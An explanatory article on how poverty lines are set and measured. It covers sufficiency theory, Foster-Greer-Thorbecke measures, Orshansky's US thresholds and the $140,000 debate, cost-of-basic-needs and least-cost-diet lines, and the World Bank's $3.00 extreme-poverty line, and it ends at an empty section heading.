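# How "enough" is defined in practice: poverty lines, minimum income standards and basic needs

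## What does a poverty line decide?

A poverty line is the level of income, consumption or living conditions below which a government, an agency or a researcher counts a person as poor. Most governments set a national line, and the World Bank sets one for extreme poverty worldwide, which has been $3.00 per person per day since June 2025. The people who set these lines use different methods. Some price an adequate diet and add an allowance for other necessities. Others take a fraction of typical income, check households against a list of deprivations in health, schooling and housing, or ask groups of citizens to agree on a minimum budget item by item. Each method has to produce a cut-off that an official can apply.

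Officials often use a poverty line to decide who gets public support. According to *Counting Approaches*, a book chapter on the origins of poverty measurement, the London School Board used Europe's first poverty line, an implicit one, in the 1880s to exempt poor families from school fees. In the United States, some benefits go only to people who are poor or nearly poor. India's central government has subsidised food in each state according to the share of the state's people below the line, and South Africa's has used poverty estimates to divide money among municipalities. A line also lets a government state how many of its people are poor and whether that number is falling.

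### A threshold of enough

Philosophers use the term "sufficiency threshold" for a level of welfare that counts as enough, below which a person has a special claim to help. A poverty line is a sufficiency threshold that somebody has expressed as a figure and acts on.

The best-known statement of the underlying idea is Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. Frankfurt argued that what matters morally about money is that each person has enough of it. If everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence" that some had more than others. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) quotes him as saying that a person has enough money when he is content with what he has, or when it would be reasonable for him to be content. Hardly anyone would say that of a person living on $3.01 a day. Official poverty lines also use a threshold, but they set it far lower than Frankfurt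 did.

*Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (Casal, 2024) compares sufficiency with other principles through an example in which there is food for only one of two strangers, one starving and the other peckish. A utilitarian feeds the starving stranger if that produces the larger sum of benefits. A prioritarian does so because a benefit has more moral value the worse off its recipient is, and an egalitarian does so because it narrows the gap between the two. A believer in sufficiency does so because the starving stranger is further from having enough. Once both strangers have enough, the first three may still find reasons to give more to one of them, but the principle of sufficiency provides none.

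The main dispute about the doctrine is whether that silence is a virtue. Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, split the view into two theses. The positive thesis is that it matters morally whether people have enough to escape deprivation. The negative thesis "denies the relevance of certain additional distributive requirements", such as equality, among people who already have enough. The two are separable, and the negative one is much harder to defend. If everyone in a country is above the threshold and a windfall arrives, someone who holds the negative thesis has no distributive objection to giving all of it to the richest citizen. According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. Shields takes an intermediate position, on which gains above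 the threshold still matter but our reasons for providing them change in kind once people have enough.

A government that uses a poverty line needs to accept only the positive thesis. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji finds a modest form of this idea in modern welfare programmes, in which people below the threshold get at least some priority over people above it. A government can accept that and still tax millionaires more heavily than clerks, though both are above the line.

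### What the line measures, and what it moves with

Most poverty lines are amounts of money, set in terms of either income or consumption. Income is what a household receives over a period from wages, rents, pensions and benefits, plus the value of any food it grows for itself. Consumption is what the household uses, valued at market prices. The two differ whenever people save, borrow or draw on savings. A farmer may receive most of the year's money at harvest but eat every day, so she could appear destitute in a survey of last month's income but not in a survey of her consumption. A pensioner living off savings may also have a low income but eat adequately. But a frugal person who could easily spend more looks poor when measured by consumption. The World Bank's *Measuring Poverty* page describes global estimates that use both measures.

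Whoever sets a poverty line must also decide what should make it rise. An absolute line stands for a fixed standard of living and rises only with prices. A relative line is a share of typical income in a society, so it rises when that income does. In Europe it is usually 60% of the median, the income of the person in the middle of the distribution.

If five people live on $1, $2, $2.90, $5 and $20 a day, three of them are poor by an absolute line of $3. A relative line set at 60% of their median income of $2.90 is $1.74, so only the person on $1 is below it. If every income doubles while prices stay the same, the number of poor people falls from three to one by the absolute line but stays at one by the relative line, because that line doubles too. Relative lines can also give a perverse result in a slump. If the people on $2 and $2.90 instead both fall to $1.60, the median falls to $1.60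 and the relative line to 96 cents, so the person on $1 is no longer counted as poor, even though their income hasn't changed.

An absolute line has the opposite weakness, because it becomes less useful for identifying the poor as a society grows richer. Haughton and Khandker (2009), in the World Bank's *Handbook on Poverty and Inequality*, point out that 27% of Vietnam's population fell below a line of $1 a day in 1998, while almost nobody in the United States would have. They recommend a relative line, suited to the country's level of development, when the aim is to find and help today's poor. A fixed line is clearly better for judging whether material hardship has shrunk over thirty years.

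### Adding up the poverty of the poor

A poverty line determines who is poor, but measuring how much poverty there is remains a separate problem. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, made this distinction standard, and economists now call the two problems identification and aggregation. Most earlier work had gone into identification. For aggregation, nearly everyone used the headcount ratio, the share of the population below the line. Sen observed that participants in a vigorous debate over whether rural poverty in India was rising had relied almost entirely on this ratio, while taking great care over price indices and consumption data.

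He thought the headcount very crude, and gave two conditions that it fails. The monotonicity axiom requires measured poverty to rise when a poor person's income falls, and the transfer axiom requires it to rise when a poor person gives income to someone richer. Among the five people above, with a line of $3, the headcount ratio is 0.60, and it stays at 0.60 if the person on $1 drops to 50 cents. If that person instead gives ten cents to the person on $2.90, the recipient reaches the line and the ratio falls to 0.40, although the poorest of the five has become poorer.

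Sen's own index weights each poor person's shortfall by rank. With three poor people, the largest shortfall gets a weight of three, the next two and the smallest one. He scaled the sum so that, if all the poor had the same income, the index would equal the headcount ratio multiplied by their average proportional shortfall. The five people score 0.27. Because a person's weight depends on how many other poor people are better off, an analyst cannot calculate the index for each region and average the results. In a 1977 study of Malaysia, the economist Sudhir Anand used Sen's index for the country as a whole but had to return to the headcount to describe who the poor were and where they lived.

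The measures that most agencies now use came out of the same difficulty in Kenya. Erik Thorbecke had advised the Kenyan government on a development plan that aimed to reduce malnutrition, needed a way to measure food poverty from survey data, and doubted Sen's ranks. The result was Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*. Their formula is

Pα = (1/n) × Σ [(z − yᵢ) / z]^α

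where z is the poverty line, yᵢ is the income of poor person i, n is the size of the whole population, and the sum runs over the poor only. The term in square brackets is a poor person's shortfall as a share of the line. The exponent α, which can be zero or any positive number, sets how much more a large shortfall weighs than a small one: doubling a person's shortfall multiplies that person's contribution by 2 to the power α. For the five people and a line of $3 the working looks like this.

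| Daily income | Shortfall | Share of the line (α = 1) | Share squared (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| $2.90 | $0.10 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| $5.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| $20.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Sum divided by five | | 0.207 | 0.111 |

With α at zero, every poor person contributes 1, and the formula gives the headcount ratio, 3/5 or 0.60. With α at one, it gives the poverty gap, 0.207. Multiplying this by five people and the $3 line gives $3.10 a day, the smallest sum that would bring all three poor people up to the line. With α at two, the formula gives the squared gap, 0.111. As the three economists acknowledged at the time, this number means little without another population or year to compare it with, but it is much more sensitive to the worst cases. The person on $1 accounts for a third of the headcount, about 65% of the poverty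 gap and about 80% of the squared gap.

The ten-cent gift from the poorest person to the one on $2.90 lowers the headcount from 0.60 to 0.40, leaves the poverty gap at 0.207, and raises the squared gap from 0.111 to 0.120. Of the three measures, only the squared gap satisfies Sen's transfer axiom.

All three measures also add up across groups, with each group weighted by its population. If the people on $1 and $20 live in one village and the other three in a second, the first village has a lower headcount (0.50 against 0.67) but a much higher poverty gap (0.33 against 0.12). Weighting the two gaps by population gives the 0.207 for all five people. *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke 2010), a look back after twenty-five years, counts this property among the main reasons the measures spread, since a ministry can see how much each region contributes to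 the national total. However, which village counts as "poorer" depends on the exponent.

Philosophers have faced the same choice. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, distinguishes giving priority to benefits for people below the threshold from giving priority to benefits that lift people over it. The two conflict when one person is just short of the threshold and another is far below it. Some defenders of sufficiency want as many people as possible to have enough, which makes lowering the headcount ratio an ethical goal.

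Whatever the exponent, the measure satisfies the focus axiom, the rule that a poverty measure must ignore changes in the incomes of people above the line, so long as they stay above it. If the $20 income rises to $2,000, or the $5 income drops to $3.10, none of the three figures in the example changes. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, describes the procedure as replacing every income above the line with the line itself, which turns the five incomes into $1, $2, $2.90, $3 and $3. The axiom resembles Casal's negative thesis but is a weaker commitment, because it only defines what "poverty" covers. Anyone who cares about the distance between $3 and $20 can measure inequality separately. The axiom becomes contentious when a poverty measure is the only thing a government tries to improve.

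### The choices behind the number

Before any of this arithmetic can begin, whoever sets the line has to settle several matters:

- what to count: income, consumption, or living conditions observed directly;
- at what level to put the cut-off;
- on whose authority, whether that of a statistical office, an international agency, a panel of experts or the public;
- for which unit, the person or the household, since surveys mostly record what whole households receive and spend;
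- over what period, because a bad month may disappear in a year's average;
- how to update the figure, whether for prices alone, for rising incomes, or by repeating the original exercise.

Indonesia's poverty rate varies widely with the line used. The national statistics agency sets separate lines for the urban and rural parts of each province, and by those lines 8.57% of Indonesians were poor in September 2024. The World Bank (2025) used the same household survey with different price adjustments and put the rate for that year at 5.4% by its line for extreme poverty. By its lines for lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, $4.20 and $8.30 a day, the rates were 19.9% and 68.3%. Before the Bank raised its lines in June 2025, its estimate by the lower-middle-income line was 15.6%, so the estimate rose even though Indonesians had not become poorer.

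When asked which rate is the true one, the Bank replied that there is "no single definition of poverty that serves all purposes". It recommends the national line for national policy, such as targeting support to the poor, and its own lines for comparing countries. This is reasonable, but it leaves the level of each line open to argument. In 1988, James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks offered a partial solution, which is to compare two populations at every line within a plausible range and trust the ranking only if it never reverses. Their test can show that one country has more poverty than another without anyone agreeing on the line. It doesn't help an office decide which families receive a benefit, because that decision requires a single figure.

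## How is the price of food turned into a poverty line?

Poverty lines based on needs usually start with food. Nutritionists can estimate how much energy and protein a person needs, but there is no scientific way to determine how many shirts or bus fares someone needs. Analysts therefore price an adequate diet and add an allowance for everything else. The ratio of the poverty line to the cost of the diet is called the multiplier. It has ranged from well under two to sixteen, and most disputes about these lines are about how large it should be.

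### Rowntree's budget for York

Seebohm Rowntree built his poverty line by adding up the cost of necessities. In 1899 his investigators visited 11,560 working-class families in York, and he published the results in 1901 as *Poverty: A Study of Town Life*. He wanted to know how many families had too little income for "merely physical efficiency" even if they wasted nothing. He took the American chemist Wilbur Atwater's estimates of the energy and protein a working man needs, and met them with cheap menus modelled on those of workhouses, without any fresh meat. For a couple with three children, food cost 12 shillings and 9 pence a week, rent 4 shillings, and clothing, fuel and sundries 4 shillings and 11 pence. The total, 21 shillings and 8 pence, was 1.7 times the cost of the food.

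About 10% of York's people lived in families with incomes below Rowntree's budget. His investigators saw signs of want in the homes of another 18%, whose earnings would have covered the budget if they had spent money on nothing else. Few families could have managed that, since the budget included no money for a newspaper, a postage stamp, tobacco or a bus fare. But the budget's severity made the count hard to dismiss, because nobody could blame bad housekeeping for the poverty of a family whose income fell below it.

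### Three times the cost of food

Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, knew budgets of this kind well but decided against using one when she worked out her poverty thresholds in 1963 and 1964. She priced only food because it was the only need for which she could find a generally accepted standard of adequacy, according to Fisher (1992) in *The Development of the Orshansky Poverty Thresholds and Their Subsequent History*.

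The Department of Agriculture published food plans at four levels of cost. Orshansky used the cheapest, the economy plan, which the department had designed for "temporary or emergency use when funds are low". Its foods made up a fully nutritious diet, but ordinary shoppers did not choose foods as well as the department's dietitians. Of families who spent that amount on food, about half had a fair or better diet and only one in ten had a good one.

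To estimate the cost of other needs, she used the department's 1955 survey of food consumption, in which families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. She assumed that an average family forced to cut back sharply would reduce food and other spending at the same rate, so food would remain a third of the total. She also assumed that when the family's food spending fell to the cost of the economy plan, its other spending would be minimal but adequate too. The poverty threshold was therefore three times the cost of the plan. Two-person families spent only 27% on food, so she used a multiplier of 3.7 for them, and she set the threshold for a person living alone at 80% of the two-person threshold.

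The third of income spent on food was an average across families at all incomes, though many later accounts describe it as the share that poor families spent. Poor families usually spend a larger share, because the share of income spent on food tends to fall as income rises, a pattern economists call Engel's law.

Using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1960–61 survey instead would have put the multiplier at just over four and raised the thresholds for most families by more than a third, because its questions about food were less detailed and it recorded less spending. Orshansky also had to compare her thresholds, derived from income after tax, with Census data on income before tax, which made fewer families look poor. *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher, 1997) quotes her calling the result "a conservative underestimate". She claimed only to have found "how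 much, on an average, is too little", not how much is enough.

Her original aim was narrower still, to compare the risk of poverty among different kinds of families with children. But President Johnson declared a War on Poverty in January 1964, and in May 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, one of its new agencies, adopted her thresholds as a working definition. By November, officials at the Social Security Administration were already worrying about how to adjust the thresholds as the general standard of living rose. In 1968 they tried to raise them very modestly for that reason, but the Bureau of the Budget forbade it, and an interagency committee decided that the thresholds should rise only with prices. In August 1969 the Bureau made them the government's official statistical definition of poverty. A subcommittee recommended in 1973 that officials draw up a new food plan and multiplier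 every ten years, which would generally have raised the line, but nothing changed. The 2024 threshold for a couple with two children, $31,812, was still essentially Orshansky's 1963 figure adjusted for inflation.

### The Supplemental Poverty Measure

The Census Bureau's annual report, *Poverty in the United States* (Bijou and Shrider 2026), now includes the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) alongside the official measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets the SPM thresholds from what families spend on food, clothing, shelter and utilities, and adjusts them for local housing costs and for whether a family rents or owns its home. The Census Bureau also counts income differently for the SPM, adding benefits such as food and housing assistance to a family's cash income, then subtracting taxes and necessary costs such as childcare and medical bills (Census Bureau 2026).

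A couple with two children might earn $45,000 and pay $12,000 for childcare. Their income is well above the official threshold. The SPM subtracts the cost of childcare, which leaves them with $33,000 before taxes and benefits are counted, compared with a threshold of about $40,000 for a typical renting family of four.

The latest Census figures, from September 2026, put the official poverty rate for 2025 at 10.2%, down from 10.7% the year before. The SPM rate was 13.1%, statistically unchanged from 13.0%. *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined*, an analysis from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), attributes the difference in trend mainly to the thresholds. Officials raise the SPM thresholds with the prices of basic goods and also, after a lag, with any growth in the real amount that families spend on them, which makes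 the SPM line partly relative to general living standards. In most years that lagged growth has little effect on the rate, but without it the SPM rate for 2025 would have fallen to 12.6%.

### The $140,000 poverty line

In November 2025, Orshansky's multiplier became the subject of a public dispute. In *The Valley of Death*, portfolio manager Michael Green (2025) called the official poverty line a lie and observed that it still rested on food budgets from the early 1960s. He wrote that most families now spend only 5 to 7% of their budgets on food at home, so the multiplier should be about 16 and the threshold for a family of four between $130,000 and $150,000. He settled on $140,000, which would classify roughly two-thirds of Americans as poor.

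Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticized the calculation in *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (2025). Green started from an official figure of $31,200, a third of which is $10,400, the implied cost of a minimum diet. Reaching his range from there requires a multiplier of about 12.5 to 14.4, while a multiplier of 16 would give $166,400. Orshansky had also counted all food, including meals out. Americans spent 12.9% of their budgets on all food in 2023, which gives a line of $80,620. The share in 1901 was 42.5%, which gives $24,470. Because the line falls as food's share of spending rises, this method could show less poverty if a country returned to the household budgets of 1901, when fewer than one American home in ten had electricity.

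The absurdity follows from Engel's law. Suppose the average family has $9,000 and spends $3,000 of it on food, while a minimum diet costs $2,000. The multiplier is three and the line is $6,000. Incomes then double to $18,000, prices stay the same, and the average family spends $3,600 on food. Food is now a fifth of its budget, so the multiplier is five and the line is $10,000. Yet the minimum diet still costs $2,000, and a family on $6,000 can buy exactly what it could before. In general,

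line = average total spending × (cost of the minimum diet ÷ average spending on food)

and since food spending grows slowly, the line rises nearly as fast as average spending. A statistician who keeps recalculating the multiplier has turned an absolute line into a relative one. *The $140,000 Question*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Green's version in effect sets the line at typical household spending, so that about half the population would be poor however rich it became.

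Winship grants that a higher multiplier would be right if other necessities had become so expensive that families had to cut back on food to pay for them. But in 2023 dollars, the average household spent about $10,000 on food in both 1960 and 2023, while median family income rose by nearly $55,000. Households therefore did not generally cut back on food, though particular families may have.

Green's second argument was a budget for two working parents with two children. Noahpinion's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly* reproduces it: $32,773 for childcare, $23,267 for housing, $14,828 for transport, $14,717 for food, $10,567 for healthcare and $21,857 for other essentials. With taxes it came to about $136,500. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl replied in *The Poverty Line is Not $140,000* (2025) that Green had treated what families typically spend as the least they could live on. The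 Department of Agriculture's current low-cost diet, the thrifty food plan, costs such a family about $12,000, and each child needs full-time childcare for five years at most. Green then conceded that his costs were those of Essex County, New Jersey, an expensive area, and proposed Lynchburg, Virginia, as more representative. In *Poverty Lines Are Hard to Define* (2025), Horpedahl looked up Lynchburg in the source Green had used, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's living-wage calculator, which put the family's required income at $93,755 and childcare for both children at $12,544.

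Part of Green's complaint holds up, even though his number doesn't. A multiplier from 1955 allows for what families bought in 1955. Few of them paid for childcare, because mothers mostly stayed at home, and health cover from the insurer Blue Cross cost around $10 a month. A single mother with a full-time job needs somebody to look after her small child. The consumer price index tracks the price of childcare, but adjusting the poverty line for prices can't add an expense that few families had in 1955. In *The Real Math of Survival?* (2025) Winship countered that even married couples whose oldest child is under six devote less than 5% of their spending to childcare. This is weak evidence about need, since parents who can't afford a nursery spend nothing on one. The SPM misses their need too, because Census statisticians subtract only the childcare that parents pay for.

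Horpedahl also used local survival budgets from the charity United Way to look for the families Green had in mind, who struggle despite incomes above the official line. He found that 80% of married couples with children could meet the budget, but only 25% of single mothers could. Another 36% of families headed by single mothers were above the official poverty line but short of the budget. There is therefore a good case that the official line is too low, and *The $140,000 Question* suggests a line of about $50,000. Making that case requires establishing the least that rent, medical care and childcare cost the people who need them, which cannot be worked out from an average food share.

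The level of the poverty line matters less for judging progress. Winship cites estimates that use a fuller measure of after-tax income. In these estimates, the poverty rate fell between 1963 and 2019 from 19.5% to 1.6% under one fixed line, and from 70% to 10.5% under a higher one.

### Reading the line off what people eat

Many poorer countries base the multiplier on how households actually spend. *Absolute Poverty* (Allen, 2017) describes the usual procedure behind the national lines from which the World Bank derives its global one. Officials choose a calorie requirement, often 2,100 per person per day. They then use a household survey to find the income or spending band in which people consume that many calories on average, and set the poverty line at that level. Economists call this the food-energy-intake method. It requires no price data, and the allowance for other goods is whatever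 those households spend on them.

This method can misclassify people because better-off people buy more expensive calories. Suppose villagers who spend 100 a month get 2,100 calories a day, mostly from maize. Townspeople eat more meat and bread, do lighter work and have more things to spend money on, so they reach 2,100 calories only when they spend 150. If prices in town are 10% higher, the standard of living that costs 100 in the village costs 110 in town, but the method sets the town's poverty line at 150. A villager who spends 105, then moves to town and spends 140, is about a fifth better off in real terms, but the method reclassifies her from not poor to poor.

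Martin Ravallion and Benu Bidani, two World Bank economists, showed in 1994 that the choice of method can reverse which parts of a country appear poorer. In Indonesia, the food-energy-intake method showed more poverty in the towns than in the countryside, but lines that represented the same standard of living in both showed the opposite. A government that relied on the food-energy figures would have directed its money to the wrong areas.

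The calorie requirement is another difficulty. Allen reports that it ranged from 2,030 to 3,000 calories per adult in ten poor countries. Some variation is reasonable, since people who do heavy work need more food. Using a model of Britain in 1841, he calculated that moving all the men from continuous strenuous labour to a mixture of moderate and light work would have reduced the population's average requirement by about 250 calories a day. Townspeople may eat less at a given level of spending partly because they need less.

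### The cost of basic needs

The alternative Ravallion and Bidani used is the cost-of-basic-needs method, which Ravallion described more fully in 1998. The analyst chooses a fixed bundle of foods that meets the calorie requirement, usually in roughly the proportions the country's poor eat them, and prices it in each region. The food part of the line then differs between town and country only as much as prices do. To set the non-food part, the analyst looks at how households near the line divide their spending between food and other things.

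In an example where the diet costs 100, households that spend 100 in total could just afford it if they bought nothing else. The survey shows that they instead spend 70 on food and 30 on other things. Ravallion reasoned that goods for which people will go hungry must be essential, so the lower line adds this 30 to the cost of the diet, giving 130. The upper line is the total spending of households that actually spend 100 on food, which here is 160. A household at the lower line could buy the diet and the barest necessities, but it will typically eat somewhat less than the diet in order to have more of other things. A household at the upper line typically gets the whole diet.

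This corrects the fault in Green's calculation, because the multipliers of 1.3 and 1.6 come from households at a low, fixed level of spending and needn't change when the middle class grows richer. But the method measures what people bought besides food, which may differ from what they needed. The 30 for non-food spending may include a funeral or tobacco as well as kerosene and rent. The upper line is also 23% above the lower one. Where many people live between the two, the choice of line can change the headcount ratio a great deal, and the survey doesn't show which line is right.

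### The cheapest adequate diet

The food bundle in a cost-of-basic-needs line follows local eating habits. Robert Allen, an economic historian, wanted a line that stood for the same needs everywhere, and asked instead what the cheapest healthy diet would be at each country's prices. Economists call this kind of problem a linear programme. The task is to choose the quantities of food F₁, F₂ and so on that

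minimise Σ pᵢFᵢ

subject to Σ nⱼᵢFᵢ ≥ Rⱼ for every nutrient j, and Fᵢ ≥ 0 for every food i.

Here pᵢ is the price of food i, nⱼᵢ is the amount of nutrient j in a unit of that food, and Rⱼ is the amount of nutrient j a person needs.

Suppose the only foods are flour, at $1.00 a kilo, and beans, at $1.60. Both contain 3,500 calories a kilo, but flour has 80 grams of protein and beans have 200. If the only requirement is 2,100 calories a day, the cheapest diet is 600 grams of flour, which costs 60 cents and supplies 48 grams of protein. If the diet must also supply 60 grams of protein, the cheapest combination is 500 grams of flour and 100 grams of beans, at 66 cents. Adding a requirement can never make the diet cheaper, and the cheapest diet never needs more foods than there are requirements.

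Allen solved the problem for twenty countries, from Niger to the United States, with four increasingly strict sets of requirements.

| Requirements per day | Average number of foods | Average kilos a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 calories | 1.0 | 131 |
| 2,100 calories, 50 g protein, 34 g fat | 2.4 | 200 |
| The same, plus iron, folate, thiamine, niacin, vitamins C and B12 | 5.0 | 344 |
| The same, plus six more vitamins and minerals | 6.4 | 426 |

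When calories were the only requirement, the cheapest diet in eight of the countries was about a cup of vegetable oil a day, on which nobody could survive. Adding requirements for protein and fat produced a vegetarian diet that would have caused widespread scurvy. The strictest set of requirements produced a diet of 763 kilos of food a year in China. Allen chose the third set, which is less strict and generally produces a diet of a grain, some oil, a little fish or milk, and a vegetable such as cabbage.

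Allen also chose the third diet because it was close to what people in poor countries ate. George Stigler, the economist who first posed the diet problem in 1945, thought that nobody should eat the solution, and people in rich countries don't. In the United States, Britain and France, people in 1961 ate nearly three times the weight of food in Allen's third diet. But in eleven developing countries, the average diet that year was only 14% heavier than the predicted one. The programme also usually selected the staple that people ate, such as millet and sorghum in Niger, maize in Zimbabwe and rice in Bangladesh. It failed in India and China, where it selected sorghum and millet although poor people also ate a lot of wheat and rice. Allen saw no reason to give Indians a costlier standard than people in Niger just because Indians prefer costlier grain.

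For everything else he itemised a budget, as Rowntree had done. It contains three square metres of housing per person, soap, fuel, lighting and clothing, but no schooling or medical care. He adjusted clothing and lighting for climate, within a range set by what poor workers had used in Bombay in the 1920s and in St Petersburg in 1907–08, and calculated fuel from local temperatures. Food takes about two-thirds of the budget in developing countries but only a quarter in the United States, Britain and France, because of high rents. The multiplier is therefore about 1.5 in the poorer countries and four in the three rich ones.

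In developing countries, Allen's line was on average about 40% higher than the World Bank's line at the time, $1.90 a day. It was below $1.90 in several African countries and almost twice that in some south Asian ones. Using Allen's line instead of the World Bank's raised the number of people counted as poor by 20% in India and 74% in China, and raised the share of Indonesians counted as poor from 14% to 46%. For the United States, Allen's line was $3.72 a day. Renting three square metres in New York took $1.76 of that, so nobody there could have lived on $1.90. By Allen's line, 4.6 million Americans, or 1.5%, were in absolute poverty.

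Allen wanted an objective standard, but he admits that the nutrient requirements are partly a matter of judgement. Pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, is widespread where men get less than 7 milligrams of it a day. The World Health Organization recommends 21 milligrams, on the grounds that the higher amount contributes to better health. A nutritionist can't settle whether the line should mark the edge of disease or the beginning of good health. Allen followed the medical recommendations. But about 90% of Indians are anaemic by current standards, so a line that required full adequacy would hardly separate the poor from anyone else. He chose his third set of requirements partly because it came closest to what poor people already ate, so eating habits, which he had kept out of the choice of foods, had some influence on what counted as an adequate diet.

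## How does the World Bank set the line for extreme poverty?

Robert Allen tried to make poverty lines comparable by pricing the same needs in every country. The World Bank instead collects the lines that the poorest countries have set for themselves, mostly by the cost-of-basic-needs method. It converts them into a common currency and uses the median as the international poverty line, which is now $3.00 per person per day in 2021 prices. The Bank counts anyone below this line as extremely poor, wherever they live, and the United Nations uses the count to track its goal of ending extreme poverty by 2030.

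### A dollar that buys the same everywhere

At market exchange rates, a dollar buys much more in a poor country than in a rich one. Trade brings the prices of goods such as wheat closer together across countries, but services such as haircuts can't be imported, so they stay cheap where wages are low. Economists therefore compare living standards using purchasing power parities (PPPs), exchange rates that make a dollar buy the same amount of goods in every country. India's urban poverty line in 2004–05 was worth $1.21 a day at PPP but only about a third of that at market rates. Somebody on the $3 line can buy roughly what $3 bought in the United States in 2021. In most poor countries, that costs much less than $3 at market rates.

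PPPs come from the International Comparison Program, which collected prices in 176 countries for 2021. *Price indexes, inequality, and the measurement of world poverty* (Deaton, 2010) describes how the programme worked in 2005. Statisticians divided household consumption into 110 headings, such as rice, bread and clothing, and listed precisely specified items under each. The African list, for example, included 200-gram pieces of smoked bonga, a fish. The statisticians averaged the prices under each heading, then combined the headings into one PPP per country, giving more weight to headings that made up a larger share of national spending.

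Tanzania is a worked example in Atkinson's *Monitoring Global Poverty* (2017), the report of a commission that advised the Bank. In 2005 the country's poverty line was about 304 shillings a day and its PPP was 482 shillings to the dollar, so the line was

304 ÷ 482 = $0.63 a day.

By 2011 Tanzanian consumer prices had risen by 69.9%, so the same standard of living cost 516 shillings. The new PPP was 586 shillings to the dollar, which gives

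516 ÷ 586 = $0.88 a day.

The line had risen by 40% in dollars, although it still bought the same goods in Tanzania and American prices had risen by only about 15%. Most of the increase arose because prices in developing countries, relative to those in the United States, were lower in the 2011 price survey than in the 2005 survey. A higher line in PPP dollars therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard of living.

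### From national lines to $3.00

The Bank infers a single poverty line for each country from its official poverty rate, because a country may have a dozen lines for different regions and household sizes. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the example of Ethiopia, whose government classed 23.5% of its people as poor in 2015. In the Bank's data for that year, the poorest 23.5% of Ethiopians each consumed $2.59 a day or less in 2021 PPP dollars, so the Bank records Ethiopia's line as $2.59.

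For the 2025 revision, the World Bank assembled 1,747 national poverty lines from 163 countries and used the one closest to 2021 for each country. According to Our World in Data, the lines of low-income countries range from about $1.50 to $5, compared with $32 in Britain and $43 in Norway. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), 23 countries were classified as low-income when they set their latest line. The median of those 23 lines was Burkina Faso's for 2022, $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00 for its extreme poverty line. It used the same method to set its lines for lower-middle-income countries ($4.20) and upper-middle-income countries ($8.30), based on the national lines in each group.

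To count the poor, analysts convert household survey data from each country into the same dollars. Where the latest survey is old, they assume that everyone's income has since grown at the rate in the national accounts, and therefore that inequality hasn't changed.

### Six lines in thirty-five years

The Bank has revised the line whenever it adopted a new round of PPPs, and it has also changed the rule for choosing it.

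| Adopted | Line per day | Price year | How the Bank chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about $1 | 1985 | Value shared by six poor countries among 33 |
| 2000 | $1.08 | 1993 | Median of the ten lowest lines among the same 33 |
| 2008 | $1.25 | 2005 | Mean of the 15 poorest countries among about 75 |
| 2015 | $1.90 | 2011 | Mean of the same 15 lines, raised with each country's prices |
| 2022 | $2.15 | 2017 | Median of 28 low-income countries |
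| 2025 | $3.00 | 2021 | Median of 23 low-income countries |

The original figure came from a 1991 study by Martin Ravallion, Gaurav Datt and Dominique van de Walle. When they converted 33 national lines into dollars, those of Indonesia, Bangladesh, Nepal, Kenya, Tanzania and Morocco all came to $31 a month. The cluster disappeared when the Bank converted the same lines at 1993 PPPs, which may be why it switched to a median. In 2008 it had a much larger set of national lines. Richer countries generally had higher lines, but this pattern did not hold among the fifteen poorest. Bank researchers took the average of those fifteen as the standard for absolute poverty.

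In 2015 the Bank kept the same fifteen lines and updated them for inflation. The change from $1.25 to $1.90 raised the line in real terms in some countries and lowered it in others, though many people took it for a tougher standard. In India, the old line was 19.50 rupees in 2005, which inflation would have raised to 32.27 rupees by 2011. The new line was 28.45 rupees, 12% lower. In Tanzania, the line rose by about 9% in real terms.

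The World Bank has always based its extreme poverty line on poor countries' own poverty lines, but it has used four different rules to choose among them. It nevertheless describes its method as unchanged since 1990.

### Why the line rose by 40% in 2025

If the Bank had adjusted the $2.15 line only for US inflation between 2017 and 2021, the line would have become $2.38. The new PPPs would have brought it to $2.46. The remaining 54 cents of the increase to $3.00 came mainly from poor countries that had raised their own national poverty lines. Our World in Data reports this breakdown from the working paper behind the revision, *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025).

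Most of those countries are in West Africa, and they raised their lines because they had improved their surveys. Longer questionnaires now record more of what households consume, such as meals away from home and non-food goods. The non-food allowance in a cost-of-basic-needs line comes from the same surveys. If households that spend 100 on an adequate diet used to report spending 60 on other things, and a better questionnaire shows that they spend 80, the upper line rises from 160 to 180. Recorded consumption rises too, so the country's poverty rate can stay the same.

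The Bank therefore has good reason to say that the increase doesn't reflect rising ambitions. But it applies the international line to every country, including those whose surveys still miss part of what people consume. In those countries the line has risen without a matching rise in recorded consumption, so more people fall below it even though their lives haven't changed.

The increase was large partly because countries near the old median raised their lines. Burkina Faso's line went from $2.16 to $3.04, the Central African Republic's from $2.16 to $2.82, and Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51. All three had been within two cents of the old international line. Mali's went from $1.95 to $3.41. Foster and colleagues found that other ways of averaging the lines gave similar results, and that national lines now cluster around $2.00 and $3.40. When the median falls between two clusters, it can move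 a long way if a few countries switch from one to the other.

### How many people are extremely poor

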